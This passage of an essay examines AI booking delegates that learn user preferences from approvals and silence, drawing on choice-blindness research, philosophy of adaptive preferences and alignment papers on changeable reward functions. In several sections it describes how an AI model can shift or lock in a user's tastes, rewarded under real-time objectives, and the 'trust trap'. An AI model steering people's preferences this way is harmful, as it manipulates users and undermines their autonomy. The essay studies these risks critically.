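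Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, habit or delivery pressure. They apply this to adaptive permissions, in which software uses a person's past decisions to predict or adjust what an agent may do later. They argue that clicking "allow" many times should not by itself count as evidence that the user wants the system to make the same decision for them in future. Treating approved commands as such evidence would repeat the confidence loop in the flight example.

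Nearly half of the respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, which is a sensible reason to approve more. So the study doesn't show that most approvals are given without thought. Its figures are self-reported, and the volunteers may have had unusually strong views about agents. Approvals are hard to interpret because a click looks the same whether the user trusts the agent or is in a hurry.

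Refusals can also be ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several of the agent's requests, and the agent continued using another method. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Similarly, if Ana swaps a flight, her delegate can infer that the flight was wrong, but not whether the problem was the layover, the airline or the departure time.

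### The case for learning from behaviour

A delegate that learned only from direct answers would learn very slowly. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 1–3% of users rated a chatbot's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and other work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied. Search engines and recommenders improved largely by learning from clicks, which require no effort from users.

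Behaviour can also reveal more than silence does. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid online workers as they read chatbot answers. When the workers compared two answers side by side, a model that saw only the text predicted the preferred one 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used the mouse and gaze data reached 64%, which is still wrong on more than a third of the pairs. The workers read in very different ways, and some barely read the answers at all. A delegate would need to know how closely its user had read something before treating acceptance as approval.

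Requests for changes are more informative. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that when a user replies "make it shorter" or "show the derivation", the next answer will on average suit that user better than the last. One such request might concern only the task at hand, but whatever recurs across many conversations probably reflects a lasting preference. The method records the language model's internal state, a long list of numbers, during its first answer and again during an answer that follows the user's feedback. It subtracts the first state from the second, averages the differences over the user's conversations, and adds a multiple of that average to the model's internal state when the user asks something new, so nobody has to describe the preference in words.

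UPSHIFT was tested on 40 simulated users and on topics that the earlier conversations had not covered. An AI judge with access to each user's profile compared answers with and without the adjustment. In the best set-up, the average score on the Elo scale, used in chess ratings, rose from 1364.0 to 1605.2 for a small model and from 1341.9 to 1591.8 for a larger one. Gaps of that size mean winning about four comparisons in five. Real users may give vaguer feedback than simulated ones, and an AI judge may not share their tastes. Still, these are large gains from ordinary conversation, and they come entirely from turns in which the user asked for something different, since UPSHIFT does not use a user's silence.

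Silence is still some evidence. If Ana really looks at a random 30% of her bookings, 28 silences in a row justify 99% confidence. A delegate that ignored them would keep asking her about a preference that she has, in effect, confirmed several times. But a delegate shouldn't give every silence the same weight regardless of what Ana was doing when the notice arrived.

### Recording what the user saw

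The simplest fix is to record whether the user looked. Ana's silence is evidence for a pick only if she opened the booking, in which case she had a 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% chance of overriding a wrong pick. Starting from 70%, the delegate's confidence after five silences should be 97% if she opened all five bookings, 87% if she opened two, and still 70% if she opened none. Most apps can already detect when a user opens a page, so this is easy to record.

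Often the delegate will have only a rough idea. Ana may have glanced at the notice on a locked phone, or opened the booking for two seconds. The delegate can then weight the silence by w, its estimate of the chance that she properly looked:

chance of silence if wrong = 1 − w × 0.42.

This gives 58% when w is 1, and when w is 0 it gives 100%, which leaves the odds unchanged. Response times could help to set w. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) uses them to estimate what people would choose if there were no default. In a vaccination example, the method predicted that 33.8% would go unvaccinated, close to the 31.5% from Goldin and Reck's approach, so the two kinds of evidence can give similar results. Gaze tracking would give a more precise estimate of w, but few people would want a webcam tracking their eyes just to get a better flight.

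Chaney and colleagues tried weighting on their simulated recommenders. In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, it made users less alike and increased their benefit. They also advise companies to log the recommender's actions alongside users' actions, so that someone can later separate its influence from users' own tastes.

For a delegate, that log should include the alternatives. A booking that Ana opened is weak evidence about layovers if the page showed only one flight. If it showed the 240-dollar flight and the 275-dollar nonstop side by side, with neither preselected, her choice is informative either way. Picking the nonstop contradicts "always wants the cheapest fare". Picking the cheaper flight shows that avoiding the layover was worth less than 35 dollars to her on that trip, a conclusion that is narrower than the line in the preference model but well supported.

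Not being overridden is also weak evidence of what a user wants if she can't afford to override. If a high change fee keeps Ana from switching, her silence reflects the fee and not her taste. A delegate gets better evidence by asking the user before it buys than by telling her afterwards, provided she reads the question.

Under these rules, most bookings would add nothing to the preference model. The delegate would store them as its own picks, separate from Ana's choices, and leave them out when it next summarises what she likes. If Ana left its notices unopened for a year, it would still be 70% sure that she prefers cheap fares. It could keep booking the flight it thinks best, since 70% is better than a guess, but it would have no grounds to stop asking her.

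## How accepting a choice changes what people like

A delegate that keeps asking Ana about layovers can still get a misleading answer if her opinion has changed. After a year, she has a favourite café at the connecting airport and says she doesn't mind the five-hour layover. At least four processes could explain this, and they differ in what triggers them and what might reverse them.

| Process | When it should affect Ana | What should weaken it |
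|---|---|---|
| Taking the delegate's pick for her own | She comes to believe that she picked the layover | Learning who really picked it |
| Valuing what she has chosen | She approves the layover herself, or decides to keep it | Leaving the decision to the delegate |
| Liking the familiar | She sits through enough layovers, whoever picked them | Perhaps time away from them |
| Never meeting the alternative | The delegate never books a nonstop | A few nonstop flights |

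If Ana never encounters the alternative, her tastes may not have changed. She is content because she has nothing to compare the layovers with.

### Mistaking another choice for one's own

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when later reports were counted. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike.

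Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Participants were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining choices they had not made as when explaining choices they had. Some praised a feature that only the face they had not chosen had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, so their original choice still had some influence.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with the kind of judgement that companies use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why it was better. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

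That figure probably overstates how little people noticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person's written explanation said that this was not the answer they had chosen. By a looser standard, 40% of participants showed some awareness, and nine people described the swapping after the task but had not objected to any of their four swaps during it. Perhaps they thought it was a software fault, or didn't think it was their job to complain. Participants' preferences may also have been weak, since they agreed with earlier raters of the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

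Caring about a subject doesn't guarantee that people will notice when their answers about it are changed. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's survey answers on the issues that divided the two sides in a Swedish general election, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. Ana might likewise miss a mistake about five hours of her day, even though she surely cares more about those hours than about the wording of a chatbot's answer.

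A larger obstacle to applying this research to delegates is that it depends on deception. The experimenter misled participants about what they had chosen, whereas Ana knows that she left the choice to her delegate. Choice blindness should affect her only if the product makes it unclear who decided, for example by labeling the booking "Your selection" or telling her at the end of the year that she "chose" nine layovers.

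The memory page resembles these experiments more closely than the booking does. If Ana opens it and reads "always wants the cheapest fare", she sees a false record of her own opinion, much like a voter shown an altered survey answer.

### How long a false record lasts

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested how a false record of people's answers affects their later opinions. In their first experiment, 140 people at a Swedish university marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 policy statements. The software then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and the experimenter went through four answers with them, including those two. Participants could change any answer they thought was wrong, but they did not correct 51.6% of the false ones.

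A week later, they rated the same statements again. Where they had accepted a false answer, their new rating was still on the false side 41% of the time, compared with 12% for unaltered answers.

This comparison overstates the effect. People were most likely to correct the software when their original opinion was both extreme and confident, so the accepted answers included more lukewarm opinions, which can easily drift across the middle of a scale. Comparing all the altered answers, corrected or not, with all the unaltered ones is fairer because the software chose at random which to alter. Within minutes, opinions whose answers had been altered moved 12.8 points further toward the false position than the others on a 100-point scale, but the difference had shrunk to about 4.6 points after a week.

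Explaining a false answer made it more persuasive. Half of the participants only read their answers aloud, while the rest also explained them. When people who had accepted a false answer rated the statements again minutes later, their opinions had moved by about 20 points if they had only read the answer aloud and 29 if they had also explained it. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. A delegate that asked Ana "Why do you prefer cheap fares?" would invite her to persuade herself that its mistake was true. "Would you pay 35 dollars to avoid this layover?" carries less of that risk because it doesn't presuppose her preference.

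Experiments with faces have given different results on how long the effect lasts. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 40 people chose between the same pairs of faces twice. They picked the same face again in 93.3% of the ordinary pairs, but in 56.6% of the pairs where the experimenter had swapped the photograph the first time. They stayed with their original choice 82.5% of the time when they had noticed the swap, and 43.8% of the time when they had not. Knowing who made a choice seems to offer some protection, although people who noticed may also have had clearer preferences to begin with.

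All of that happened in one session. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, asked people in Singapore to rate the faces again after about 16 days. On the first day, participants rated the face they had chosen above the one they had rejected by 0.68 standard deviations in ordinary pairs and by 0.38 in swapped pairs. At the second rating the gaps were 0.54 and 0.55, so the difference between ordinary and swapped pairs had disappeared. Only 25 people completed both ratings, too few to rule out a small lasting effect.

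In these experiments, people received each false message once. A delegate that keeps making the same mistake about Ana could send her the same false message with every booking. This might renew the effect before it fades, or it might give her more chances to object.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Psychologists have believed since the 1950s that people come to value what they have chosen. The main evidence came from Jack Brehm's free-choice design of 1956. A participant ranks a set of items, chooses between two that are close together in the ranking, and then ranks the whole set again. Researchers calculate

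spread = places the chosen item rises + places the rejected item falls.

The average spread is usually positive. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. People who have turned down something attractive feel better if they decide it wasn't so attractive.

Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the design can produce a positive spread even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose Ana likes hotel A slightly more than hotel B and would usually rate them 7 and 6 out of 10, but her ratings vary a little from day to day. On Monday she happens to give both hotels a 6. On Tuesday she chooses A because she likes it more. On Wednesday she gives her usual ratings of 7 and 6. Choosing A appears to have made her like it more, but it only revealed a preference that Monday's ratings didn't show.

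To measure the problem, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose after the first ranking and before the second, as in Brehm's design, and their average spread was 2.20 places. The others chose after both rankings, so the choice could not have affected either one, but their average spread was still 1.75 places.

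By that comparison, about four-fifths of the usual effect does not come from choosing. The remaining 0.45 places might be a real effect or chance, since the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed that the theorem Chen and Risen presented alongside the experiment is incorrect as stated, though a version can be recovered. The result with the art prints doesn't depend on the theorem.

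The critique makes many older experiments, and some newer ones, hard to use as evidence. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing studies with the original design. A sound test has to prevent people's existing tastes from determining what they choose. The card trick with faces does this because the experimenter decides which face the participant holds.

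Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments that avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences (*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*). But *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large pre-registered online experiment, found no support for an effect of merely choosing when the decisions involved risk. The effect is probably real for some kinds of choice, such as between pictures, but it may not extend to decisions about money. Ana's choice between 35 dollars and five hours is only partly about money, so it is unclear whether the effect applies to it.

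### When a computer does the choosing

Ana mostly doesn't choose her flights, so the most relevant experiment compares people's own choices with a computer's. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) asked people to rate how happy they would be to holiday in each of 80 places. The researchers then paired the places, mostly matching ones that the person had rated equally.

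Twenty-one participants pressed left or right to choose between two places whose names, they believed, had flashed up too briefly to read. The screen had shown only strings of symbols, and the computer revealed the places after the participant had pressed, so existing tastes couldn't guide the choice. Yet participants afterwards rated the places they had "chosen" higher than before, by around a tenth of a point or less on a six-point scale. Their ratings of the rejected places didn't change.

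In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 participants, the computer picked the holiday and the participant only pressed a button to indicate its pick. Ratings did not change reliably for either the selected or the rejected places. Across all three experiments, the combination of whether a place was selected and whether the participant made the choice best explained the changes in ratings.

This is encouraging for people who use delegates. If Ana never opens her notices, her delegate's choice of a layover alone shouldn't make her like layovers more. But the groups were small, the holidays were imaginary, and the computer picked at random. Ana asked her delegate to act for her and thinks it knows her tastes, so its picks may feel more like her own than a random machine's would.

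The experiment also suggests that asking Ana for approval could make her slightly fonder of the wrong flight if she approves it without much thought. Under propose-then-confirm, she taps "approve" and the layover becomes partly her decision. The same could happen if she opens a finished booking, sees the 150-dollar change fee and decides to keep the flight. In both cases she has a decision to justify to herself, whereas a user who ignores the notice does not. Asking first still gives her a chance to refuse, which probably matters more than avoiding a shift of a tenth of a point.

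A related explanation is that people infer what they like partly from what they have done. According to *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, they seem to do this even when their past choices aren't valid evidence. Ana might scroll through a year of itineraries and conclude that she doesn't mind layovers, which is the same mistake a delegate makes when it learns her tastes from its own bookings.

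### Familiarity and displayed ratings

People also tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. It doesn't require a choice or a belief about who made one, so it could affect Ana even if she remembers that the delegate booked every flight.

The café is a plausible example. On the first trip the airport is confusing, and by the tenth Ana knows where to sit and which queue to avoid. Some of her new tolerance is then a real improvement, since a five-hour wait bothers her less in a place she knows. If she would now pay only 40 dollars to avoid the wait instead of 60, her delegate's rule has become less wrong. But knowing one airport doesn't help her much at another, and she still gets home just as late.

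A delegate can also influence how people judge an experience by telling them in advance how much they will like it. Adomavicius and colleagues found in 2013 that seeing a recommender system's ratings shifted people's own ratings toward those shown. If Ana's delegate labels a flight "95% match" and asks her to rate it afterwards, her rating may partly reflect the label. The delegate would get a more independent rating if it hid its prediction until she had answered.

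### Never meeting the alternative

Suppose Ana wrongly believes that nonstop flights leave at inconvenient times. She would find out if her delegate booked her a few, but it never does, so she goes on believing it. If she instead expected too much of layovers, she would probably correct that mistake, because she would sit through one and be disappointed. People who see only their delegate's picks can therefore keep undervaluing whatever it leaves out, even though they soon learn what the picks themselves are like.

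How much a delegate leaves out depends on what it knows about its user. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had 348 people choose 10 to 15 items from each of three 150-item catalogues, one each of films, books and podcasts. AI agents then picked the same number from the same catalogues. A generic agent had no information about the person, while a personalised one had a 20-line summary drawn from the person's ChatGPT history.

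Matz and colleagues measured distinctiveness by how unpopular the picks were, so a set of blockbusters scores low. For variety across genres they used

variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k,

where k is the number of genres and pᵢ is the share of picks from genre i. With six genres, a list of 12 films scores 1 if it has two from each, 0.39 if it has six dramas and six comedies, and 0 if it has only dramas. They also measured how psychologically varied each set was. The table compares the agents' picks with people's own, using the same standardised difference, d, as the research on defaults.

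| Measure | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety across genres | +0.29 | no clear difference |
| Psychological variety | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent's picks were far more conventional than people's own, though slightly more varied. Once personalised, the agent picked less popular items than people had picked themselves, but each person's set became a little narrower psychologically.

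An earlier part of the study suggests that narrowing can happen even when the user likes every option. For each of 1,000 Facebook users, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that the user already followed. The personalised version's picks were less varied across topics than random picks from the same pairs (d = 0.31), and so were the generic version's (d = 0.21).

In the catalogue study, the agents' picks lost more distinctiveness and variety when the agents chose items one at a time instead of as a set, and when they relied on the person's earlier choices in the same field instead of a general summary. Both practices are common in delegates. Ana's, for example, books one trip at a time and looks mainly at past trips. However, agents that knew a person's choices in the same field were better at distinguishing users with unusual or varied tastes from the rest, especially when they picked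 a whole set at once.

Matz and colleagues compared sets of picks, so their results don't show that anybody's tastes changed. One result even suggests that recommendations can leave people's tastes largely unchanged. For some participants, ChatGPT had sorted the catalogue to put its recommendations first, but this made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their own picks were. Those participants could still see all 150 items, whereas someone who delegates the choice may never see the items the delegate passes over.

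### Users who notice the drift

So far Ana has been passive, but people can also notice their tastes changing and resist. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) cite surveys in which users adjust their clicks strategically, then work out mathematically what such users could achieve against a recommender.

In the simplest version, with no influence from friends, x is the user's opinion on a scale from −1 to 1 and u is the position of the recommended item. If the user follows the recommendation,

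new x = α × original x + β × current x + (1 − α − β) × u.

If the user ignores it,

new x = (α × original x + β × current x) / (α + β).

α is the weight of the user's original opinion, and β is the weight of the current one. Suppose both are 0.3, Ana starts by hating layovers (−1), and every booking pushes her toward liking them (1). If she accepts them all, her opinion rises to about 0.14, slightly in favour. If she refuses the next three, it falls to −0.86.

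Mollabagher and Naghizadeh model a "reactive" user, who lowers their chance of clicking whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it started. They prove that if recommendations and friends' opinions stay far enough from the user's original opinion, the chance of clicking eventually falls to zero. The recommender can then influence the user only through friends who keep clicking. Reacting also makes the user miss content they might have enjoyed, so it is worthwhile only for users who care enough about keeping their original opinion.

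Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model assumes that people return to their original opinion. They base this on hedonic adaptation, the idea that people settle back to a baseline after a temporary change. In the recommender simulation by Jiang and colleagues, each click raised the user's interest a little further, and tastes became extreme instead. The fading effects in the Swedish and Singaporean experiments fit a return to baseline better, but they followed a single false message. Sharot and others reported in 2012 that changes in holiday ratings after blind choices lasted two to three years, so some shifts may not fade so quickly. None of these experiments observed people who had used a delegate for months. To learn how such people's tastes change, researchers would have to measure them before and after that period and compare them with a similar group who kept choosing for themselves.

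A delegate is also harder to resist than a recommender. Ana can ignore a recommended film, but she has to override the booking to avoid a layover her delegate chose.

Ana also has to know that she has changed. Strandberg's participants left half of the false answers uncorrected minutes after giving the true ones, and Ana would have to remember what she thought a year ago. Her delegate could help by saving her own statements with their dates. If she once told it that she would pay 60 dollars to avoid a long layover, it could show her that statement the next time she says she doesn't mind one.

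## When an adapted taste is still the user's own

Suppose Ana's delegate shows her the old statement. She reads that she would once have paid 60 dollars to avoid a long layover, thinks about it, and says that today she would pay 10. The line about cheap fares is now a nearly correct prediction of what Ana will say.

It is harder to settle whether it serves her. The delegate can book the 240-dollar flight with the layover or the 275-dollar nonstop. The layover saves her 35 dollars, which leaves her 25 dollars worse off by her old taste but 25 dollars better off by her new one, since avoiding a layover is now worth only 10 dollars to her. The answer therefore depends on which taste should count.

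### Behind the back

The term "adaptive preference" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, whose *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him. It would be a good reason only if satisfying the wants he still has were all that mattered. A company that defends Ana's layovers by saying she doesn't mind them is relying on the same poor reason.

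Elster doesn't object to every adjustment. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) describes Elster's contrast between changes that happen "behind the back" of a person and character planning, in which someone knows what is available and deliberately shapes their wants to fit. Ana is character planning if she takes a lower-paid job and decides to put up with layovers, but not if she drifts into tolerating them while her delegate books her travel.

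Elster also offers a test. If a person wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, then necessity can't have shaped the want. Ana passes, since she could always have asked for a nonstop. But the test fits cases like the fox's, where the grapes were out of reach, better than it fits users of delegates. Ana could have had the nonstop, but either she wasn't shown it or she would have had to pay a change fee.

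Some of the signs Elster associates with adaptation are more useful here: people who adapt without noticing tend to disparage what they can't have and to change their wants more than they need to. So the delegate could ask which flight Ana would take if both cost 240 dollars. If she still picks the layover, or insists that nonstops are always cramped, she may have changed her wants more than she needed to. If she picks the nonstop but wouldn't pay 35 dollars extra for it, her new taste looks more like a considered judgement about money.

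Almost every taste forms without a decision, which is a problem for Elster's distinction. Colburn points out that people don't plan to be hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks those wants are suspect. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, adds that giving up a want because it is out of reach is often healthy. She once hoped to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people with such hopes sensibly drop them. If adaptation alone disqualified a taste, Ana would have few tastes left for a delegate to follow.

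### Would the taste survive an explanation?

Colburn's solution is to object only to covert influence. An influence is covert if it can be the real explanation of what a person wants only while it stays hidden from them. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience leave wanting ice cream and believe they want it for its taste. If they learn about the frames, some may stop wanting ice cream and others may find their own reasons to want it, but the frames alone no longer explain what they want.

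Ana's café passes this test. She can say "I know that airport now, so the wait bothers me less", and this is still true once she knows her delegate chose the airport. But suppose she says she prefers layovers because nonstops leave at bad times, when the real reason is that her delegate has never booked her a nonstop. Her explanation depends on her not knowing about the delegate's part. A delegate could therefore tell Ana why she has had so many layovers and see whether she still prefers them.

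Her answer wouldn't be conclusive, because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily gave reasons for choices they had never made. Ana might similarly invent a reason for keeping a taste she had only drifted into. Colburn also concedes that his argument depends on his own account of autonomy, in which people decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly.

Other philosophers care less about where a taste came from. They think many adaptive preferences are rational and worth satisfying, as long as the person would endorse them on reflection. Ana might well endorse hers, since she is less irritated at airports and spends less on fares. This view avoids condemning ordinary tastes, and it allows Ana to keep a change that began with someone else's mistake.

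But the person reflecting has already changed. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. On reflection she sides with obedience, but her upbringing taught her to. If the process that changed Ana's taste also changed the standards she reflects with, her endorsement does little to show that the taste is her own. Asking for more reflection helps only up to a point, because nobody could endorse a taste in the light of every alternative they might have had.

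### What people can do and be

The economist Amartya Sen distrusts reported satisfaction for a different reason. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes him as saying that a person who is ill-fed and unsheltered can still be happy after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Nussbaum retells one of his examples. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, 45.6% of widowers surveyed near Calcutta called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, even though widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care.

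Sen and Nussbaum therefore judge people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and to be. Nussbaum still gives weight to what people want. She describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who, before a government programme, felt no anger about their lack of clean water. Afterwards they protested to the local government, and they wouldn't have chosen to go back. Their preference matters to her argument because they had known both ways of life.

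By this standard, Ana's layovers are not much of a problem. Five hours in an airport lounge don't take away anything a decent life requires, so she resembles the would-be opera singer more than the widows. A standing error about health insurance could be a bigger problem. If a delegate wrongly records that its user doesn't care about seeing a doctor, and the user gets used to untreated pain, the user's saying "I'm fine" shouldn't settle the matter.

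Somebody then has to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, criticises Sen for refusing to commit to a list, and she supplies one. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum relies on the idea of an adaptive preference without giving a clear account of it. Nussbaum's arguments are also about the basic principles of a state, and she allows that preferences may be a good guide elsewhere. A company would have much less authority than a legislature to use such a list to overrule people's stated wants.

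The philosopher Serene Khader warns against treating people as if they couldn't speak for themselves. According to a review of her *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she thinks oppressed people choose reasonably among limited options, and that the problem is that they don't flourish, not that they lack autonomy. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that the usual criticism of preference satisfaction assumes a questionable concept of preference.

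This warning is useful in Ana's case. If she keeps a layover only because of the change fee, she has chosen sensibly among bad options, and the remedy is to give her better ones rather than doubt her judgement. But Khader's approach still needs a standard of flourishing, which again raises the question of who sets it. It also gives little guidance when a person would flourish either way, as with most of what a delegate buys.

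For everyday purchases, I would therefore give most weight to whether the user still has the taste after an honest explanation and some recent experience of the alternative. For health, safety or basic freedoms, the user's contentment shouldn't be enough.

### Which Ana should the delegate serve?

A delegate needs a rule it can compute, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such rules could look like. In the paper's model, θ stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge an outcome, including tastes, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change θ, and a reward function R_θ scores each action from the point of view of a person in state θ. If no course of action is best under every θ the person could reach, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and a designer has to choose which states'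 scores to add up.

Suppose Ana takes ten trips with the two fares above. If the delegate always books the layover, she dislikes the first two layovers and has her new taste from the third trip on. If a nonstop counts as zero, a layover scores −25 by her old taste and +25 by her new one.

If we score each flight by how Ana feels about it at the time, the ten layovers total 2 × (−25) + 8 × 25 = +150, so the delegate should change her taste. If we score the whole year by a single taste, they total +250 by her final taste and −250 by her original one. The first total also depends on the length of the plan, since layovers only break even over four trips and come out ahead over five or more.

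Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which apply to Ana as follows.

| Objective | Taste that judges each flight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ana's at the time | Can reward changing her tastes |
| Final reward | Ana's at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Ana's at the start | Can hold her to tastes she has outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the delegate | Gives up on improving them, and can still influence her |
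| Constrained real-time reward | Ana's at the time, but the delegate must not alter how her tastes develop | May leave the delegate almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Ana's at the time, looking one step ahead | Plans poorly, and can still influence her |
| Privileged reward | One that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every taste she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

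Some of these objectives are close to current practice. Carroll and colleagues liken the real-time objective to recommenders that maximise clicks over time. They liken the final objective to the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, because the raters judge an answer after reading it. A company that judged its delegate by a year-end satisfaction survey would also be using Ana's final taste.

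ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every taste the user could come to have. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that can't be made better by one taste without becoming worse by another. If Ana would have booked nonstops herself, the delegate may book them for her and save her the trouble, but it may not switch her to layovers. If the delegate adopts the rule after her taste has already shifted, though, she would now book layovers if left alone. Switching her back would be worse than inaction by her new taste, so the rule preserves the effect of the original mistake.

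The mathematics also can't determine whether an influence is good. If the layovers were piano lessons, which a pupil hates the first two times and then enjoys, the scores could be identical. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose tastes change without having a theory of how to do it.

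### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that an AI will influence its user and propose to limit how much. They measure the gap between the tastes a person is expected to have with the AI and those they would have under some baseline:

gap(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

Here t is the time, θ_t is the person's preferences at that time, π is the AI's policy and π₀ is the baseline policy. E is the expected value under each policy, and d is a measure of distance. The AI must then satisfy two limits:

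gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B, and gap(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

T is the end of the period, B is the total influence budget and δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Let θ be what Ana would pay to avoid a long layover, and suppose it would stay at 60 dollars under the baseline. With the delegate, it falls by 5 dollars a trip, so the gaps are 5, 10, 15 and so on. If δ_max is 20, the delegate exceeds that limit on the fifth trip, when the gap is 25. If B is 100, it exceeds the budget on the sixth, when the gaps add up to 105.

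Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so a sudden jump of 20 dollars would be acceptable. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step, so a single permanent shift of 10 dollars uses up the whole 100 in ten trips. Because the formula compares expected values, a delegate equally likely to push Ana up to 100 dollars or down to 20 would show no gap.

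Choosing the baseline π₀ is harder than fixing any of these. Suppose Ana's pay cut alone would have lowered her figure from 60 dollars to 30, and with the delegate it is 15. The gap is 15 dollars if we compare this with what would have happened without the delegate, which is within the limit of 20. If we compare it with her original 60, the gap is 45, and the delegate is blamed for a decision Ana made about her own money.

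It is fairer to compare Ana's tastes with those she would have developed without a delegate, but nobody can observe those once she uses a delegate. They would also have been influenced by pre-ticked boxes on airline websites, advertisements and hearing about her friends' trips. A company could estimate how her tastes would have developed from similar people who book for themselves, but their average might miss the tastes that make her different, and people who book for themselves may become rare.

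Kanwal and Tran don't settle on one baseline. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and comparison with a human tutor in education. For Ana, the equivalent might be a competent travel agent, though travel agents have their own habits and commissions. They also admit that a baseline without intervention isn't enough when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Carroll and colleagues have the same difficulty defining inaction, and advise more caution where it is hardest to define.

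Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits avoids part of this problem. It requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. If Ana thinks nonstop flights leave at inconvenient times, the delegate can check her belief against a timetable without knowing what she would have wanted in a life without delegates.

### Asking after the change

Once Ana's taste has moved, asking her what she likes will tend to confirm the preference model. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that when an AI is retrained on fresh preferences, a person whose tastes have become locked in may just express the same tastes again.

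In the model from Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant learns from its user while pulling the user toward its own picture of them, so the two can come to agree partly because the user has changed. Suppose Ana's figure starts at 60 dollars and the delegate's estimate at zero. At each update, the estimate moves 20% of the way toward Ana's current figure, and her figure moves 10% of the way toward the estimate. With no other influences, the two converge on 40 dollars and are less than 2 dollars apart after ten updates. The delegate has learned a good deal, but Ana's figure has also fallen by about a third. If the delegate learns nothing and only pulls, they converge on zero. Checking only whether the two agree would give the same good result in both cases.

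Tomašev and colleagues call a related danger a "trust trap". In their model, people keep using an assistant as long as its picture of them matches their values, even if the picture and the values have both drifted away from what would serve those people well. High usage therefore doesn't prove that the delegate is right.

To detect a change in Ana's taste, the delegate needs evidence from before the change. Before making its first booking, it could ask her how much she would pay to avoid a layover. Her earlier bookings are useful too if the delegate records their circumstances, since the wrong line may have come from fares she chose as a student. The delegate can't tell from these records which taste is right, but it can see what has changed since it took over.

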